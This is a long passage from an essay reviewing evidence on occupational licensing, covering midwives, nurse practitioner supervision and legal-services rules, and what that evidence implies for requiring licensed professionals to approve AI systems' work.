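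Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where customers request quotes for jobs such as painting and plumbing. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a badge showing that the website had verified the person's licence. In a 2019 draft, they described how they isolated the badge's effect. After a professional submitted proof of a licence, the website took a few days to check it, for reasons unrelated to the professional. Customers became no more likely to hire the professional when the badge appeared, but hiring jumped after a first review.

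This doesn't show that licensing is useless. The NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020) points out that customers may assume that everyone who bids complies with the law. Airline passengers don't ask to see the pilot's licence either, but few would conclude that pilots don't need one.

Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same occupation. In the 2019 draft, Oregon's rules for painting contractors, which required 16 hours of classes and one exam, were about average. Connecticut's rules for electricians, which required two years of experience and three exams, were one standard deviation stricter. A difference of that size was associated with 2.4 percent fewer quotes and 2.5 percent higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were about 17 percent higher. Customers gave no better ratings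 and were no more likely to use the website again.

Farronato and colleagues caution that customers cannot rate the parts of a job they cannot see, and that the study's data may miss rare but serious mistakes. A homeowner may give an electrician five stars without knowing that a loose connection will start a fire three years later. Reviews can probably replace a licence for a painter, whose customer can look at the wall, but they are a poor substitute where the worst errors are hidden or show up late.

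### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from early twentieth-century midwifery in the United States. Women usually gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife in charge. Many midwives had no formal training, and infection after childbirth was the leading cause of maternal death. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used death records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began to license midwives. It compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a licence with the change in states that did not.

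They found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. About 650 women died for every 100,000 live births in their data, so that is roughly 45 to 50 lives saved per 100,000 births. The reduction is across all births, including those that doctors attended. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If licensing did not change that share, deaths among midwives' patients must have fallen by about 18 percent.

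A general improvement in hygiene is unlikely to explain the fall in maternal deaths in states that licensed midwives. Anderson and colleagues found that licensing was not associated with fewer deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Maternal deaths did not begin to fall in the year before a law took effect. The estimate also held up when the researchers accounted for the quality of water and milk and for each state's own trend.

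This study measures deaths, which are a better measure than customer ratings because death records include people who went without the service. Friedman complained that professions ignore these people. If licensing had made midwives scarce and some women had turned to an untrained neighbour, any resulting deaths would have counted against licensing. Overall, licensing midwives saved lives even after counting any such deaths.

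It is harder to tell which part of the licence reduced deaths. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam, while Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. North Carolina had no licence until 1935 but required midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient. If handwashing accounted for most of the reduction in deaths, a hygiene rule with inspections might have saved many of the same lives.

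The history also suggests that the more prestigious licence isn't necessarily the safer one. By 1900 most states licensed doctors, and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies from the period found that mothers were more likely to die in the care of a doctor than in the care of a trained midwife. Doctors may have had the harder cases, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Midwives who had learned to keep their hands clean and to call for help were better prepared for a normal birth, despite having less medical training.

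Other research on health care is less favourable to licensing. As Anderson and colleagues recount, Kleiner and Kudrle compared the teeth of Air Force recruits from states with strict and loose licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, though there was evidence that basic dental work cost more there.

The findings may differ because the laws had different starting points. All states already licensed dentists, so Kleiner and Kudrle measured the effect of making an existing standard stricter, much as Farronato and colleagues did for home repairs. The midwifery laws introduced a standard where there had been none. A first requirement can remove the most dangerous practitioners, while further requirements may exclude people who were already good enough. Anderson and colleagues warn that a small change to today's rules may have quite different effects from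 a first licence.

### From opticians to doctors and lawyers

Multiplying the income of American doctors or lawyers by 12 percent would not give the cost of licensing them. The 12 percent estimate comes from occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there is no unlicensed state to use as a comparison. Kleiner and Soltas describe their main findings as "uninformative" about these two professions.

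Licensing increases customers' willingness to pay by a larger amount in occupations that more states license. If this trend continues to occupations that every state licenses, a licence there raises willingness to pay by about 50 percent, enough for the benefits to exceed the costs. But the effects vary widely between occupations with similar amounts of licensing, and the trend may not hold for medicine and law. This extrapolation also relies on willingness to pay, which is least informative when customers can't judge what they are buying.

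Even if it is right to license doctors, a particular task might not need a doctor. Dispensing opticians, for example, fit glasses and contact lenses according to a prescription but may not examine eyes or diagnose disease, and only 21 states license them. A person can believe that eye surgeons need a licence and still doubt that opticians do. Requiring a doctor to approve a routine prescription renewal is closer to licensing opticians than to licensing eye surgeons. The 12 percent figure still doesn't apply to renewals, but the research on occupations like the optician's is a reason to ask for evidence about the task itself.

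A licence is more likely to be worth its cost when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose it adds $15 to the price of a service and prevents one mistake in every 10,000 jobs. Customers then pay $150,000 for each mistake prevented, which is worth paying to prevent a death but not a badly painted wall. The true cost is higher, because this calculation leaves out people who can no longer afford the service.

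The case for licensing is also stronger for credence goods, whose quality customers can't judge even after buying them, because reviews and reputation do little to drive out bad practitioners in those markets. Much of medicine and law meets both conditions.

Finally, the training has to improve performance on the task that the law reserves for license holders. Midwives' training in cleanliness addressed the main cause of maternal death. Three years of law school, however, may do little to help someone fill in a standard form. For a professional who checks an AI system's work, the relevant training would be practice at finding that system's errors.

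The effect of requiring a doctor also depends on the safeguards already in place. An AI system that renews prescriptions under a state's supervision differs from an untrained midwife in 1900 because regulators can test the system, limit it to certain drugs and shut it down. If those safeguards work, requiring a doctor as well is more like adding another exam to an existing licence than introducing a licence for the first time. If they don't, the doctor may be the patient's only protection, and the midwifery results are the better guide to the requirement's effects.

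## What happened when nurses needed a doctor's supervision?

Nursing provides the closest measured precedent for requiring a doctor between an AI system and a patient. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who examines patients, diagnoses illnesses, orders tests and prescribes drugs. Many US states allow this only if the nurse has an agreement with a physician, who typically earns about twice as much. Other states have dropped the requirement, so economists can compare costs and patients' health with and without it.

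Physicians train for about twice as many years as nurse practitioners, and the difference in hours of clinical practice is even larger. O'Reilly's article for the American Medical Association (AMA), *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, gives 10,000 to 16,000 hours for physicians and 500 to 720 for nurse practitioners. The nurse practitioners' hours cover only graduate training, not any earlier years of work as registered nurses.

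### How a collaborative practice agreement works

The usual arrangement is a collaborative practice agreement, a contract between the nurse and a physician. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Restrictions to Care*, the agreement can limit where the nurse works, what procedures they perform and which drugs they prescribe, and it can require the physician to review patient records. The foundation is suing to overturn some of these rules, but it also reports supporters' arguments that the agreements clarify who is responsible for what and give newly qualified nurses a mentor.

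Milbank Memorial Fund's *Investing in Primary Care* (2025) counts 28 states, plus Washington, DC, where nurse practitioners have full practice authority, meaning they can practice without an agreement with a doctor. Pacific Legal Foundation counts 35 states that allow independent practice, but 17 of them require a period of supervised work first. In Arkansas that period is 6,240 hours, about three years of full-time work.

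A physician who signs one of these agreements does not normally approve each prescription before the patient gets it, so the arrangement is closer to retrospective review, or to making a named professional accountable for the service, than to sign-off.

### What the supervision consists of

*The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) reports an autumn 2017 survey of 8,701 nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses in 29 states. About 6,300 of them worked under such an agreement. Only half of these nurses spoke to their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and about 62 percent were in touch by phone, text or email that often. About 57 percent said the physician reviewed patient records.

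Yet 94 percent had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team in the past month. Nurses evidently do ask doctors for advice, though not necessarily the doctor who signed the agreement.

One in five nurses said they or their employer paid the physician a fee. Among the 213 nurses who paid a monthly fee out of their own pocket and reported the amount, the median was $500 and the range was $4 to $4,167. Pacific Legal Foundation cites that median as an average. A nurse who pays $500 a month and sees 300 patients a month could cover the fee by charging less than $2 more per visit.

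More than half of nurses in practices run by nurses reported a fee, compared with 18 percent in large health systems. Rural nurses were also more likely to face a fee. After adjusting for such differences, Martin and Alexander found that new nurses were about as likely to report a fee as experienced ones, although new nurses presumably need more supervision.

About a third of the nurses Martin and Alexander surveyed had lost or needed to change their supervising physician, and a third said the terms of their agreement significantly restricted their care of patients. Martin and Alexander work for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and did not survey physicians, who might describe the same supervision differently.

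### What changed when states relaxed the rules

In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims to find that stricter rules for nurse practitioners raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3 to 16 percent. Supervision fees alone are unlikely to explain this, because most nurses pay none. Weaker competition may matter more, since they also found that physicians earned less where nurse practitioners had more independence.

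In a working paper, Kleiner and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that the supervision rules affected the quality of care. Two of their measures were infant mortality and malpractice insurance premiums. Neither is likely to change much if a nurse misses an ear infection at a check-up, so the result is reassuring only about serious harm.

Independence also seems to make care easier to get. Markowitz and Adams found that nurses work longer hours, and are more likely to be self-employed, where the law does not require physician oversight. *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) compared states that changed their laws at different times. After nurses gained independence, people had more routine check-ups and better care. Patients with conditions that good primary care can usually control made fewer emergency visits. Traczynski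 and Udalova attribute these gains to less administrative work for physicians and nurses, and to patients needing less time and effort to get care.

The effect on health is less clear. Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, found that patients with several chronic conditions turned to nurse practitioners most. Ahn (2026) reports in *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence* that these patients' annual visits to nurse practitioners rose by 46 percent within four years. Diagnoses of common chronic diseases increased, but patients did not report better health. This may be because treatment takes years to help, or because people rate their health lower after learning that they have diabetes. According to *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, parents did rate their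 children's health higher after similar reforms, with the largest improvement among older children and those from poorer families.

Most of this research cannot identify which patients saw a nurse practitioner. If nurse practitioners treat a fifth of patients and the care they give becomes 5 percent worse, the average for all patients falls by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss.

*Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) avoided this problem by counting malpractice payouts and disciplinary actions against nurse practitioners themselves. Twenty states ended physician oversight between 1998 and 2019. Neither payouts nor disciplinary actions for unsafe care or improper prescribing rose afterwards. But the average state had only about three nurse practitioner payouts a year, so the study could have missed a moderate increase.

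Physicians' malpractice payouts fell by 21 to 24 percent after the change. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported a fall of up to 31 percent. Part of the explanation is that a supervising physician may be liable for a nurse's mistake without ever having met the patient. But physicians made about 181 payouts a year in an average state, so a fall of 21 percent is nearly 40 payouts a year, which seems too many to attribute to nurses' mistakes alone. Physicians may also have had more time for their own patients, or the states that changed their laws may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

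### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, let its nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, even in states that still required it. Chan and Chen (2022) compared the nurse practitioners with physicians in the VHA's emergency departments in *The Productivity of Professions*. They revised the paper in December 2025 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2026.

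The departments sent younger and healthier patients to the nurse practitioners than to the physicians, so the raw figures are not a fair comparison. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed for 120 minutes on average and cost less to treat, while the physicians' patients stayed for 175 minutes.

Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff schedule, which emergency departments generally set months in advance. A patient who arrives on a Tuesday when two nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one than a similar patient who arrives on a Tuesday when none is. The day a patient falls ill is close to random, so Chan and Chen compared days with more and fewer nurse practitioners at the same hospital, allowing for the time of day, day of the week, month and year. Their data covered 1.1 million visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

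Suppose that having one more nurse practitioner on duty raises the share of patients who see one by 20 percentage points and lengthens the average stay across all patients by 2.2 percent. If the days being compared are otherwise alike, seeing a nurse practitioner lengthens a stay by 11 percent (2.2 divided by 0.2).

The method would fail if hospitals scheduled more nurse practitioners for days with sicker patients, or if having nurse practitioners on duty slowed the physicians down. Chan and Chen found that patients were about equally ill however many nurse practitioners were working, and saw no sign that nurse practitioners' presence affected physicians' performance.

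On average, nurse practitioners kept patients 11 percent longer, or about 18 minutes, and raised the cost of the visit by 7 percent, or $66. They also raised preventable hospitalizations, which good earlier care could usually have avoided, by 20 percent over the next 30 days, or one extra stay for every 400 patients. The estimate for deaths was too imprecise to show whether they rose or fell, ranging from 34 fewer to 11 more per 10,000 patients.

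The nurse practitioners seem to have made up for weaker diagnostic skills by gathering more information. They consulted specialists more often and ordered more X-rays and CT scans. They also prescribed antibiotics more readily, which is sensible when you're unsure whether an infection is dangerous, but more of their patients still came back with infections.

Despite the difference in averages, the two professions overlap considerably in performance. Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. They measure performance by the medical spending that results from a case, including any preventable hospital stay, so the estimate does not directly compare patients' health. Within each profession, the gap between a clinician at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th was about three times as large as the average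 gap between the professions, so a medical licence is only a rough guide to who will do this work well.

Chan and Chen also estimate that assigning a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients to nurse practitioners instead of physicians would cost an extra $129 million a year, even after savings on wages. If nurse practitioners took only the least complex quarter of cases, the extra cost would be $29 million.

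### How the American Medical Association uses the research

The AMA campaigns against letting nurse practitioners work independently. Its *Summary of studies on scope of practice* (2025) begins with Chan and Chen's results on costs, stays and hospitalizations but leaves out the 38 percent figure. O'Reilly's article for the AMA does mention that performance varied more within the professions than between them.

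Much of the other research in the AMA's summary compares nurse practitioners with physicians and does not test supervision. At the Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, for example, Medicare patients whose main clinician was not a physician cost $43 more a month than physicians' patients, despite having less complex needs. This is a reason to prefer a physician. But the other clinicians already had access to a collaborating physician, which suggests that collaboration did not eliminate the difference in cost.

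One study in the summary found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were 20 times more likely to overprescribe opioids in states that let them prescribe strong opioids independently than in states that restricted their prescribing. That difference is worrying, but the states may differ in other ways. Markowitz and Smith cite later work by McMichael that tracked prescribing as laws changed. Nurse practitioners prescribed more opioids once they were independent, but physicians prescribed fewer, and the total fell.

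*Quality of Nurse Practitioner Practice*, a list of research from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, includes a review of 17 studies on mental health patients in primary care. In the strongest of these, nurse practitioners provided care that was generally similar to physicians'.

### Why the results differ

Dropping a state's supervision requirement is a smaller change than replacing a physician with a nurse practitioner, as happens for some VHA patients. The first removes a supervisor whom many nurse practitioners spoke to less than once a month, while the second removes the physician's own examination and judgement. Chan draws this distinction in Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an AMA interview, and calls for research on whether supervision would narrow the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians. Removing a nominal supervisor could do little harm even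 if replacing a physician does some. Consistent with this, McMichael's *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (2025) found that nurse practitioners did not change how they cared for patients after states relaxed the rules.

The effect on patients also depends on what care they would otherwise get. Suppose 1,000 people in a town have a serious illness, and physicians have time to see 700 of them and correctly diagnose 90 percent of those they see. If nurse practitioners diagnose 80 percent correctly and see the other 300 people, they find 240 illnesses that nobody would have found. If they instead take over 300 of the physicians' patients, they find 30 fewer illnesses than the physicians would have.

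The difficulty of the cases explains only some of the difference between nurse practitioners and physicians. In Chan and Chen's study, nurse practitioners raised costs by 7 percent for fairly simple patients, 12 percent for the most complex quarter and 25 percent for patients with the most dangerous conditions. They also raised preventable hospitalizations among simpler patients but not among the most complex, perhaps because they gave the sickest patients so much extra care. The study therefore doesn't show that nurse practitioners match physicians on easy cases.

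But an easy case in an emergency department may still be harder than routine care elsewhere. An otherwise healthy patient with chest pain needs a diagnosis, whereas a patient renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets already has one. Chan and Chen note that Currie and Zhang found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians in VHA primary care. Most of the non-physicians were supervised at the time, however, so either the easier work or the supervision could explain the result.

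### How far the comparison with AI holds

The experience with nurses shows that a law can make a physician responsible for someone else's work without making the physician check it. If a state required a physician to supervise an AI system, the physician could likewise collect a fee and accept some legal risk but rarely look at a case. The research on nurses is much less informative about a rule that makes a physician examine every AI output, because physicians seldom review every case under collaborative practice agreements.

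Requiring a licensed professional to approve an AI system's work would probably affect prices more than nurse supervision did. A nurse practitioner's salary makes up much of the cost of a visit, so a supervisor adds a fairly small share. If an AI system drafts a prescription for 10 cents and a physician charges $5 to approve it, the physician's fee is 98 percent of the cost.

When a state ends physician supervision of nurse practitioners, it removes a second layer of accountability, but patients can still sue nurse practitioners and a state board can still take away their licences. If a state lets an AI system prescribe without a physician, there may be no licensed person to hold accountable, so the law has to make the company or someone else answerable.

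Nurse practitioners can also recognise when they need help. In the Veterans Health Administration, they consulted specialists more often than physicians did, although no law required it. An AI system may be able to refer difficult cases, but its developer has to show that it does so reliably, including when it would otherwise give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The largest difference between nurse practitioners and AI systems is how widely their mistakes spread. If a nurse practitioner who sees 3,000 patients a year misunderstands a drug interaction that affects 1 percent of them, 30 patients are at risk. An AI system with the same misunderstanding and 3 million patients would put 30,000 at risk. A supervising physician who saw only a few of those cases might take them for isolated mistakes, while someone who compared cases across the system would be more likely to see the pattern.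 The developer could then correct the error for every patient at once, which no one can do for thousands of nurses.

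## What does the lawyers' monopoly cost, and do lawyers do better work?

American law has few equivalents of the nurse practitioner. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, count seven states that have created a new tier of legal helpers below lawyers and ten more that are considering one. Elsewhere, people who cannot afford a lawyer usually must find free help or manage alone. Reserving legal work for lawyers therefore also harms people who never hire one.

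### The people who get no lawyer

Low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems, such as evictions and debts, according to *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* from the Legal Services Corporation, which Congress created to fund legal aid. The organisations it funds turn away 49 percent of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, for lack of money, and only 29 percent of the people they do help get full representation. To qualify in 2026, an individual can earn no more than $19,950, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*, so the number turned away leaves out many people who earn more but still can't pay a lawyer.

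The 92 percent figure comes from the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), and the corporation now cites it when it asks Congress for money. The figure includes problems for which nobody sought a lawyer and some that a lawyer could not have solved. The number of people turned away is firmer evidence of need, because they asked for help and qualified for it. Ending the lawyers' monopoly would let volunteers and software do some of the work of legal aid, though it would not fund legal aid.

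Many of the people without lawyers are defendants in debt collection lawsuits. Curl and colleagues report that these lawsuits grew in the United States from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 percent of the defendants lose by default, because they never respond and the court rules for the collector without examining the claim. Many of the claims would fail if the court examined them, because the defendant has already paid, the time limit for suing has passed, or the collector has the wrong person. The judgment still lets the collector take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

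### How two rules raise the price

Besides the rules against unauthorized practice of law, most states have ownership rules, which forbid lawyers to share fees with nonlawyers or let them own part of a law firm.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that the ownership rules keep small firms inefficient. Curl and colleagues summarise her evidence, a 2017 Clio survey covering 40,000 customers. In an eight-hour day, the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. Clients paid an average of $260 an hour, so a lawyer took in about $416 a day, or $52 for each hour at work. Hadfield puts lawyers' effective pay at $25 to $40 an hour, presumably after rent and other expenses.

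On this account, most of the $260 pays for the time lawyers spend finding clients, doing paperwork and chasing payments. A large company could centralise those tasks, and Hadfield estimates that it could sell legal help for $30 to $50 an hour, but no one has actually charged that price. Lawyers can already form large firms or pay a specialist to send out their bills, yet most small firms have not grown this way. Outside investors might solve the problem, but clients who need a lawyer only once or twice in their lives may be expensive to find.

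An AI company that needs lawyers to approve its system's advice generally can't hire them and sell the approved advice itself, because non-lawyers may not own a law firm. It has to sell its software to independent law firms, which then set the price the public pays.

### LegalZoom and Upsolve

LegalZoom sells legal documents that its software prepares from customers' answers, and it has faced lawsuits over unauthorized practice of law for more than a decade. Customers in Missouri sued in 2011, and the company compensated them and changed how it operated. The North Carolina State Bar won a consent judgment in 2015, trademark lawyers in California brought a similar suit in 2017, and a plaintiff in New Jersey began a class action in 2024. The suits did not keep LegalZoom's product off the market, but Curl and colleagues cite them as an example of how the rules deter new services. Such suits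 are more likely to deter a charity or a small start-up that cannot pay for years of litigation.

The North Carolina judgment let LegalZoom keep selling documents there if a lawyer licensed in the state reviewed its blank templates. One review covered every customer who used a template, whereas sign-off would have required a lawyer for each sale. Reviewing templates works well for fixed forms, but a chatbot that writes a new answer each time has no template to review.

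The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to help New Yorkers respond to debt collectors' lawsuits. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025), the state has offered a one-page response form since at least 2015. Defendants tick boxes to claim defences, but some boxes use terms such as "laches" (an unreasonable delay in suing). Upsolve planned to train volunteers to give free advice on whether to respond and which boxes to tick. One volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a South Bronx pastor whose parishioners often asked him for such help. New York counts legal advice to a particular person as the practice of law, so the volunteers would have broken the law.

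The volunteers would have had little discretion under the plan described in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (Kaplan, 2026). They had to follow a 12-page guide that listed questions for each defence and explained which answers justified ticking its box. They also had to tell clients who wanted to countersue the collector to consider finding a lawyer. Upsolve would have followed up with clients to check that the advice matched the guide. Software could ask the same questions and apply the same rules.

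Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued New York's attorney general in January 2022, arguing that the ban violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge found that they would probably win and stopped the state from enforcing the ban against them. In September 2025, the Second Circuit overturned that order. It accepted that the ban restricted speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test, because the ban does not depend on the content of the advice. New York therefore had to show only that the ban serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

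Judge Kaplan applied this test in March 2026 and dismissed the suit based on the complaint alone. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objected that under this ruling no evidence could show that such a law restricts too much speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which has since returned to the Second Circuit. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question now is whether the state needs evidence that the advice harms anyone.

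After more than four years of litigation, nobody has measured how often the volunteers would tick the wrong box. The courts have been deciding what the constitution permits, not whether the ban protects debtors. Legal aid organisations and consumer law experts supported New York in the appeal, so opposition to Upsolve's plan does not come only from lawyers who might lose fees. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sided with Upsolve.

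### How lawyers compare with other advisers

England is a good place to compare lawyers with other advisers because anyone there may give legal advice. In *Contesting Professionalism* (2003), Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson studied a pilot programme that paid both solicitors' firms and nonprofit advice agencies to help people with problems such as debt, housing and welfare benefits. Overall, the agencies' advisers did better work than the solicitors. The best predictor of quality was specialisation rather than professional status.

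The agencies also spent more time on each case, so the study does not show that non-lawyers are cheaper. It also does not show that an untrained person could do as well, because the advisers worked for established organisations with public contracts. Kritzer's *Legal Advocacy* (1998) similarly found that in hearings in the United States, including appeals over unemployment benefits, experience with the type of hearing mattered more than a law degree.

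In 2011, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of English lawyers, and several other bodies had experts assess 101 English wills that shoppers had obtained from different providers. About a quarter of the wills failed, including about one in five of those from solicitors and about one in five of those from unlicensed will-writing companies. The sample was small enough that the test could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups, but it found no evidence that a solicitor's licence prevented bad wills.

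In 2013 the Legal Services Board recommended that the law reserve will-writing for regulated providers, which could have included will-writing companies. The government refused. Both sides could cite the same finding, that many unlicensed providers wrote bad wills but so did solicitors, who were already regulated.

These studies compare different kinds of advisers. To measure what a lawyer adds for people who would otherwise have less help, or none, researchers must account for differences between people who get lawyers and people who don't. A tenant who finds a lawyer may be better organised or have a stronger case. The American legal scholar James Greiner and several co-authors solved this problem with lotteries. Legal aid offices often have more applicants than they can represent, so the researchers chose at random who would be offered representation.

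The results varied widely:

- **Unemployment benefits.** Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied people in Massachusetts who were offered help from Harvard law students with their appeals. About 76 percent of them won, compared with 72 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The offer also delayed decisions by about two weeks.
- **Evictions in a district court.** In a trial by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), about two-thirds of tenants who were offered full representation kept their homes. Only about one-third did so among tenants who got more limited help, such as advice on filling in forms.
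- **Evictions in a housing court.** The same researchers ran a similar trial in a specialised Massachusetts court and found no significant benefit from full representation.
- **Divorce.** In Philadelphia, low-income people who were offered a lawyer were several times as likely as others to have obtained a divorce eighteen months later, according to *Trapped in Marriage*, by Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and Sherman.

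How much the court does for people without lawyers may be part of the explanation. In unemployment appeals, the official in charge questions the witnesses and looks for the relevant facts, so a representative may have little to add. Many people the Harvard students did not represent also found help elsewhere. The two eviction trials involved different courts and legal aid offices, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

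Few of the divorce cases required much legal argument. The lawyers mainly got people through a complicated procedure, and a court that simplified its forms might achieve some of the same effect without lawyers. But a tenant in a contested eviction may need someone to negotiate with the landlord's lawyer and argue before a judge.

None of these trials compared lawyers with trained non-lawyers or tested how well lawyers check an AI system's draft. The trials support keeping lawyers for some disputes, but they do not show that a lawyer must approve every document. A law degree doesn't guarantee careful checking, since lawyers have filed AI-written briefs that cite invented cases.

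### Arizona and Utah loosen the rules

Arizona and Utah began to relax their rules in 2020. Arizona let people who are not lawyers own law firms, but its reform did not let them do a lawyer's work. Utah created a regulatory sandbox in which approved organisations could get waivers of the ownership rule, the ban on unauthorized practice, or both. According to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), the number of authorised firms grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona between 2022 and April 2025 and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah.

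Utah's programme shrank because its regulators narrowed the eligibility rules, which now favour services for people who otherwise go without help. Curl and colleagues note that lawyers and business groups had petitioned the supreme courts of both states to limit the reforms. The fall in numbers is therefore weak evidence about whether Utah's firms served their clients well.

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that participants had provided 76,216 services by January 2024 and drawn 14 complaints, about one for every 5,400 services. Nine of the complaints alleged a harm that the regulator tracks, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary service. The regulator also audited the quality of service three times and found it at least satisfactory. By April 2025, the number of complaints had reached 20.

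Utah does not count the services that ordinary lawyers provide, which makes a comparison difficult. IAALS, the research institute where Cornett and Bednarz work, reports 631 complaints about lawyers in 2023, when the state had 9,432 active lawyers. To match the sandbox's complaint rate, the average lawyer would have needed to provide about 360 services that year, more than one every working day. Many lawyers surely provide fewer, so the sandbox looks no worse. But a sandbox service may be a small task that gives a client little to complain about, and neither sandbox clients nor lawyers' clients can complain about mistakes they never notice.

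Utah's evidence is of limited use for judging AI, mainly because lawyers stayed involved. About 80 percent of the services came from lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved. Other people or software provided the rest, also with some involvement by a lawyer. The only organisation the state authorised in its most innovative category never opened for business. The 20 complaints therefore reflect new ways to organise lawyers and their helpers, and provide almost no evidence about software that works alone.

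The evaluators also have some stake in the reforms. IAALS published the model that Utah largely based its sandbox on, and Lucy Ricca, one of the Stanford researchers, was the first director of the office that ran it. Their data may still be sound, but outsiders have judged Arizona's reforms more harshly.

In early 2026, *The Arizona Republic* published an investigation based on court records and interviews with clients. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that more than a dozen of the state's new firms face accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The allegations include illegal robocalls and a deceptive scheme involving victims of car accidents in Alabama. At least half the firms do business in other states, and some work more like call centres that pass cases to other lawyers. The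 state had disciplined only two firms, both mildly. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money advising applicants.

The Stanford researchers had found little sign of harm in Arizona, but they relied on published disciplinary orders, which would miss clients who never complained or whose complaints did not lead to an order. One of the researchers, Natalie Knowlton, replied that the newspaper's investigation does not show whether the new firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. Her objection is fair, since lawyer-owned firms also attract lawsuits and complaints. Still, the newspaper's findings show that a short list of disciplinary orders is poor evidence of safety when the regulator does little checking.

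Critics also object to who has invested in Arizona. Private equity companies and litigation financiers, who fund lawsuits in return for a share of any winnings, own a growing number of the firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona May Crack Down on Referral Law Firms* (2026), many of the firms gather personal injury claims and mass torts (claims by many people over the same product or event) and refer them to lawyers around the country. Such cases suit investors because a successful claim produces a payment to share, whereas a debtor who defeats a debt collector only keeps money they already had. Outside investment in legal services can therefore grow without reaching the people with the greatest unmet need. The only nonprofits in either programme that focused on low-income people were in Utah, which also waived rules on who may do legal work.

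Arizona tightened its rules in March 2026. Firms must now provide legal services themselves, not just referrals, and devote at least part of their business to people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The state's supreme court later refused a licence to an applicant with too little connection to Arizona, although a divided committee had recommended approval (*Administrative Order No. 2026-98*, 2026). Other states have moved to keep the firms out. California has prohibited fee-sharing with firms owned by non-lawyers since January, and similar bills were advancing in Colorado and Illinois in April, according to The Washington Times (2026).

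### Why cheaper legal work may not make justice cheaper

Curl and colleagues want states to reform these rules, but argue that reform alone would not make legal help cheaper. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. Success in a lawsuit depends partly on doing better than the other side. If AI lets both sides write ten motions for what one used to cost, each may have to write ten to keep up, and clients would then pay as much as before for the same chance of winning.

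Curl and colleagues' historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, but they also multiplied the number of documents, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding too many documents or handing over masses of irrelevant ones. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average yearly cost of large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited and that it is hard to say what computers caused. Costs could also have risen because companies faced more or larger lawsuits.

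Even if the arms race ends, people will still have to read what AI systems write. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Without more judges, cases would take longer or get less attention.

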